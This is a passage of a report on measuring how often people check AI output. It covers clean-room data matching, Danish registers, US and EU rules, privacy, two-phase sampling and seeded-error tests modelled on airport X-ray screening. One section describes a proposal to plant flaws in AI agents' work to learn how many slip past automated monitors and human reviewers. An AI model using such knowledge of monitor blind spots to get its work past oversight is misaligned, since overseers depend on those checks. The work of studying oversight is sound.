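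Missing participants could still distort the result. Suppose half of all developers depend heavily on AI and spend 5% of their time on review, while the other half spend 15%. If the heavy users don't take part, a study will find 15% when the true average is 10%. METR also found that developers who ran AI agents often worked on something unrelated while they waited, which made it hard for them to report how long a task took. A recording would show when they switched tasks, but researchers would still have to match each minute of reading to the right agent. People who know they are being recorded may also read more carefully than usual.

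### OpenAI's match with employment data

A provider can join its logs to somebody else's data without either side seeing the other's rows. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues did this in 2025 for *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper that shares its title with the later four-country study. They used a data clean room to match about 130,000 users of ChatGPT's personal plans to employment data from public sources. A clean room is a protected environment that runs approved calculations on the combined data and releases only totals, in this case for groups of at least 100 users.

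Matching ChatGPT users to employment records showed who uses it for work. About 57% of messages from people in computer-related jobs concerned work, compared with about 40% from people in non-professional jobs. The match can't show whether people checked the answers, because employment records contain only a person's occupation, education and industry. People with a public professional profile are also easier to match, so the sample over-represents office workers.

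The same technique could link sessions to a list of outcomes, such as letters that an insurer had to correct. The provider would contribute the sessions and the insurer the corrections, and the calculation would return the share of corrected letters whose writers had questioned the draft in the chat. But a minimum of 100 users would rule out many single firms, including the employer with 60 contract summaries and four errors.

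A clean room also does not solve the problem of consent. OpenAI left out people who had opted out of having their chats used to train models, but the people it included had not signed up for this study. Most of them would probably object more to having their chats matched to their mistakes at work than to being counted in a table of occupations.

### Danish registers

Denmark's statistics office can link a person's survey answers to their official records, because the population registers give each resident a number that also appears in records of pay and employment. Humlum and Vestergaard used these links in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). In late 2023 and again in 2024, they surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, such as accounting, teaching and software development. The linked data cover about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces.

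Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. But official records showed no measurable effect on their earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Without those records, the researchers would have had only the workers' own reports of what AI had changed.

This is the only link to official records that provides any evidence on checking, and that evidence comes from the survey. About 8% of workers said that chatbots had created new tasks for them. Some now reviewed the quality of AI output, and some teachers tried to detect whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework. The 8% figure is a poor measure of how many people check, because someone who glances over a draft before sending it probably wouldn't call that a new task.

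A register can only confirm what an authority already records, which includes the purchasing manager's salary but not the wrong notice period. The survey also covered an early period, when people mostly used chatbots and had few agents to supervise. Its great advantage is that Statistics Denmark can invite workers from the whole population, including those who don't use AI, and compare the people who answered with those who didn't.

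### Bills and plans that would widen access

Most recent proposals in the United States concern jobs. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. As introduced, it would require major companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many positions they had left unfilled, because of AI. These reports would include the purchasing manager only after the manager had lost the job. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation played a part, but this also covers workers only when they are losing their jobs.

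The federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the statistical agencies to use data they already collect to study AI's effects on work. It names the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms whether they use AI. A firm that uses AI would answer "yes" whether its staff check all of the output or none of it. The agencies could learn more by adding a question on whether staff review AI output before it leaves the firm, but the answer would depend on what one manager believes the other staff do.

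In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A chatbot is covered only if regulators place it in one of those categories. Providers now decide which outsiders study their users, as Anthropic did when it selected three groups for its pilot. The law could take that decision away from them where it applies. But access alone would not reveal any more checking, because a chatbot's usage records don't cover what people do in other programs, such as Word.

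The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems, for instance to select job applicants, to assign trained people to oversee them and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces from a camera, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The log must show who they were. None of the American proposals requires a similar record of human checking.

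The record still consists of names, and two officers can confirm a match as quickly as a developer can click "approve". The requirement covers a small number of systems, which don't include tools that summarize contracts. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have required an employer that relied mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone to have a human reviewer examine the decision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that it required employers to notify workers about even the most innocuous tools.

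### Privacy, trade secrets and surveillance

A chat linked to a job title and an error reveals more about a person than any of the three alone. Zaman and Garimella's results show that removing names does not protect privacy adequately. Clean rooms and statistics offices are safer because the combined rows never leave the protected environment. But as with Anthropic's minimum group sizes, the rarer the task, the less anyone can learn about it.

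Aggregating the data doesn't settle whose consent is needed. When a manager pastes a contract and a colleague's comments into a chat, neither the colleague nor the supplier named in the contract has agreed to the research. Researchers can reply that a yes-or-no answer about whether the manager checked the output contains no information about either of them. That argument holds for totals that a provider calculates on its own servers, but it is much weaker for donated logs, because the researchers receive the full text.

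Trade secrecy is a reasonable objection to handing over transcripts, which may contain prices, unreleased products or a client's legal position, but it is a weak objection to reporting rates. Firms already give statistical agencies their payroll and revenue figures, and US officials who disclose confidential statistical data face up to five years in prison. Providers also worry that detailed figures could help competitors or people planning abuse. Delaying publication and using broad categories would address most of this concern.

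Some individual workers also keep their use of AI secret. 虎嗅网 describes a legal assistant whose AI-drafted letters were so good that two partners asked how he wrote his prompts, but he didn't want to share his method. An executive at another firm found that employees were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. People who hide their use of AI from an employer will not give that employer an accurate account of how they check its output.

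This makes surveillance the most serious objection to compulsory reporting by employers. An employer has to measure its staff before it can report on them, and no rule stops it from using the data for other purposes. Some managers in Anthropic's interviews already start the day with AI-generated reports on each employee's workload and error rate, and can immediately ask why someone slowed down during a particular hour. Employers could easily add review times to such a system.

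A legislature could forbid employers to use the figures in appraisals, and could ask for totals by department only. Neither rule would be easy to enforce, and the measurements might become unreliable as reviewers adjusted to them. Reviewers have a reason to approve documents unread where managers reward speed, and could leave documents open longer than they need if regulators treated long reviews as proof of good oversight. A statistics office that surveys workers directly, as in Denmark, avoids both pressures because the answers never reach the employer, but it has to rely on workers' own accounts of what they checked.

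## Designing a study that measures how much output is checked

Workers' accounts are more reliable when they concern one recent piece of work and a researcher can compare some of them with other evidence. A provider can use its usage log to choose which work to ask about. For example, it could select sessions at random and, if the purchasing manager's came up, ask the manager what happened to the summary.

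An employer could follow much the same procedure as a provider, and a regulator could set the definitions and inspect the results.

### What to count

The share of output that counts as checked depends on whether researchers count responses, tasks or finished products. Suppose a manager asks for three versions of a contract summary and compares only the last one with the contract. The share checked is one third if researchers count responses, but 100% if they count tasks.

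Finished products are the best unit for a study of oversight, because nobody needs to check a draft that is discarded. But the log lists sessions, so researchers would have to sample sessions, ask what product each one led to, and leave out those that led to none. A report based on three sessions is three times as likely to enter the sample as a report based on one, so it should be given a third of the weight.

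People are a poor unit of analysis for measuring how much output is checked, because sorting them into checkers and non-checkers would put nearly everyone in the same group. In the survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot responses some of the time but not always. Only 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

The study also needs to define what counts as a check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that Google and the Ad Council Research Institute ran in the United States in May 2025. Of 890 people who gave a valid answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 25% described comparing it with other sources. A study could report either figure as the share of people who check, depending on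 its definition, though some people may have left out details to keep their answers short.

*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) has more useful categories. It sorts students into those who verify an answer independently, those who ask the AI to check its own work, those who check only when something looks wrong, and those who don't check. In the example below, a product counts as checked if a person tested it, or compared at least one statement in it with something other than the model's answers, before anyone used it. A manager who compares three of twelve statements with the contract meets this definition, so researchers should also record how much each check covered.

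A study should also account for stakes, since 38.9% of respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 sessions involve high stakes and that people check 76% of those, compared with 52% of the rest. The overall rate is 53%, but it rises to 60% if each high-stakes session counts ten times. No data can show that ten is the right weight, so it is better to publish the two rates separately. Researchers should also rate the stakes before they learn whether anyone checked, because knowing could influence the rating.

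### Using the log to draw the sample

Two-phase sampling is a standard statistical method for this kind of problem. Researchers first collect easily obtained information about a large group, then use it to choose a smaller group for a measurement that takes more work. According to *Choosing good subsamples for regression modelling* (2022), the method dates back at least to work by Neyman in 1938. Health researchers use it when they have computer records for every patient but can check only some of the records by hand.

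*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes a method, published by Tenenbein in 1970, that is well suited to usage logs. A fallible classifier labels every case, an exact one labels a subsample, and the researcher combines both sets of labels to estimate the share of cases in a category. In a study of checking, the fallible classifier is the model that detects visible checking in transcripts, and the follow-up on the subsample replaces the exact classifier.

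In this hypothetical example, the model detects visible checking in 2,000 of 10,000 sessions and none in the other 8,000. Researchers follow up 200 sessions from each group.

| | Sessions | Followed up | Checked | Share checked | Sessions that each follow-up represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible checking | 2,000 | 200 | 180 | 90% | 10 |
| Silent | 8,000 | 200 | 88 | 44% | 40 |

The share in the first row is below 100% because some of the model's labels are wrong. The estimate for all sessions weights each group by its size:

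0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.44 = 53%

The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.2² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.8² × 0.44 × 0.56 / 200) = 0.056

Even with perfect labels, the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100% based on the log alone, for the reason given earlier about silent sessions. The follow-up narrows this to between 47% and 59%, or about 6 percentage points either side of the midpoint.

The researchers don't need to know the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. If it had labelled sessions badly, the two groups would have been more alike and the margin of error somewhat wider, but the estimate would still be right on average.

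Using the log to group sessions improves precision only if researchers divide their follow-ups well. Two groups of 200 would give a margin of error of 5.6 points, worse than the 4.9 points from a plain random sample of 400 sessions. The equal split does worse because half the follow-ups go to the visible group, which contains only a fifth of the sessions and in which people nearly always check. The best division, with about 53 follow-ups in the visible group and 347 in the silent one, would give a margin of 4.5 points. An equal split still makes sense if researchers also want to test the model's labels.

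Nobody knows the best division before the study starts, because it depends on the rates the study is meant to find. *Two-phase analysis and study design for survival models with error-prone exposures* (2020) addresses this problem in medical research with a pilot wave, whose results guide how the rest of the sample is allocated. Here, researchers could follow up 50 sessions from each group and then decide where the other 300 would help most.

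The log is more useful for finding rare sessions. If 500 of 10,000 sessions are high-stakes, a random sample of 400 would contain about 20 of them, and the margin of error for that group could be 22 percentage points. If researchers use the log to pick 150 high-stakes sessions, the margin falls to about 8 points. They then need to give those sessions less weight when calculating the overall rate, because high-stakes sessions are more common in the sample than in the log.

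### Finding out what happened

About a week after a session, the provider or employer could show the user the conversation and ask what happened to the output. Asking before the user has sent the work may prompt a check that would not otherwise have happened, but after several months people may have forgotten what they did. "What did you do with the summary before you sent it?" is a better question than "Did you check it?", which encourages people to say yes.

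*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of scientists, acknowledges that answers can still overstate or understate checking. If one in ten people who didn't check says they did, the true rate in the example is 48%, not 53%. Researchers should collect stronger evidence for part of the follow-up, such as edits to the document, confirmation from a colleague who reviewed it, or screen recordings from people who agreed beforehand.

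People who don't answer can cause a much larger error than sampling does. Suppose only 60% of each group respond, and those who do report checking at the same rates as before. Checking is then reported in 32% of all sessions (0.6 × 53%), and nothing is known about another 40%. The true rate could be anywhere from 32%, if none of the people who didn't answer checked, to 72%, if all of them did. Sampling error widens this range by about 5 points at each end.

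Inviting ten times as many people would shrink only those 5 points. Raising the response rate to 80% would narrow the main range to 43–63%, so spending on reminders and payments may help more than spending on a larger sample.

The researchers should publish this range next to the 53%, with the counts for each group, the response rates and the exact questions. Readers can then apply their own assumptions about people who ignore the question. If they assume that those people check half as often as people who answer it, the estimate would be 43%.

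### Checking without finding the error

People may check AI output and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In 71 tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the required test did not reveal. Participants did some further checking in 65 of these tasks (91.5%) but fixed the fault in only 28.

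Participants had often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it.

Their confidence didn't indicate whether they had caught the fault either. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a test of a new display for reviewing agents' work. People found errors faster and felt more confident with the display, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

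If people who check find 43% of faults, as they did in the programming study (28 of 65), then checking 53% of sessions would catch about 23% of all faults, assuming faults are equally common in checked and unchecked work. The share of faults that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 43% should not be taken as typical, and an employer would have to measure the rate on its own work.

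### Planting known errors

An employer can do this with seeded errors, which are known faults that somebody inserts into work to see whether reviewers catch them. For contract summaries, the procedure could be:

1. Tell staff that some drafts over the next six months will contain planted errors, and get their consent, without saying which drafts.
2. Choose errors like those that Claude has made before, such as a wrong notice period or a missing exception to a liability cap.
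3. Insert them into a small random share of drafts and keep the correct versions in a register.
4. When a reviewer marks a draft as ready, hold it back, record whether the error is still there, and restore the correct text before anyone can use it.

The fourth step limits where the method is acceptable. An employer that controls how documents leave the firm can guarantee that the planted error doesn't leave with them. A provider can't guarantee that an error planted in a consumer chatbot's answer will be contained, because the user may act on the answer immediately.

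Planted errors need to be realistic because the study uses the share that reviewers catch to estimate how many real errors they miss. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and also find 30 real ones. If real errors are equally easy to find, those 30 are 60% of the total, so there were about 50 real errors and reviewers missed 20. If reviewers find only 40% of real errors, there were 75 and they missed 45.

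*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for companies whose AI agents do much of their research. The companies would plant flaws in the agents' work and report the share that gets past both automated monitors and human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, say that nobody has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's test of approvals in Claude Code, which planted a dangerous command, used the same idea at an earlier stage.

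### What airports have learned

Many airports have used seeded errors for years. Their X-ray machines insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the machine reveals whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake item.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether test-image scores reflect how well screeners catch real items. The study analysed 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more test images were also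 more likely to catch the real items, so the scores are useful for comparing people or periods.

The scores are less useful as absolute rates. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, lower than their hit rate on the test images, probably in part because some of the images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and the ratings implied that 34% were unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, which is not how a terrorist would hide one. A notice period of 900 days would be a similarly unrealistic error to plant in a contract summary.

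Scoring individuals also requires a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 test images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 if the scores have consequences for the screener, which took 214 images on average. A manager who reviews ten summaries a week, with an error planted in one of every fifty, would take almost ten years to encounter 100 planted errors. The method is therefore suitable for measuring departments, but not for appraising individuals.

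Testing people can also change how they work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T that appeared in only one of every ten displays. People tend to miss rare targets, but the students missed fewer after the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained a T. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Reviewers who often see planted errors in notice periods might likewise get better at finding wrong notice periods but not wrong liability caps.

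This may be good for the firm, but the test then overstates how well people checked before it began. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. To get a baseline without this problem, a firm can have an expert review a random sample of summaries that staff finished before the firm announced the test, and count the real errors left in them.

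### Mistakes that spoil the result

Some mistakes leave traces that researchers can look for before they publish.

| Mistake | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Averaging all 400 follow-ups without weights | The example gives 67% instead of 53%, and the figure rises as the visible group's share of the follow-ups grows |
| Treating several sessions from one person as independent | Answers from the same person nearly always match, so the published margin is too narrow |
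| Leaving "check" undefined | Far more people say they checked than can name what they compared the output with |
| Asking before the work has gone out | Edits to documents cluster in the hours after the question arrives |
| Assuming that people who don't answer behave like the rest | People who answer only after a reminder report less checking than those who answer at once |
| Planting errors that are too easy | Reviewers catch nearly all of them, while customers and colleagues keep finding real ones |
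| Reusing the same planted errors | Reviewers get better at catching the old ones but not new ones |
| Rewarding reviewers for every error they report | They also flag more statements that are correct |

The first mistake is well known in medical statistics. *Two-Phase Sampling Designs and Analysis Approaches for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) warns that analyses generally give biased results if they ignore how researchers chose the subsample.

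Missing results can make even a well-designed programme less useful. A US Government Accountability Office audit (GAO, 2016) found that airports' results on test images were missing from the national database in every year it examined, because software was incompatible and results were not uploaded automatically. The gaps limited the Transportation Security Administration's ability to use the results to improve training. In an office, gaps could also arise because departments with poor results are slow to report them, so a study should publish how many results each department was due to send and how many it sent.

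Employers can also run a cheap test without planting errors, by comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often the machine is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests this comparison and argues that someone who never overrules a fallible machine isn't reviewing it. That rule is too strict for small samples. If 5% of summaries contain an error and a careful reviewer catches 60% of them, the reviewer has a 54% chance of correcting nothing in 20 summaries. In 300 summaries, the chance is about one in 9,000.
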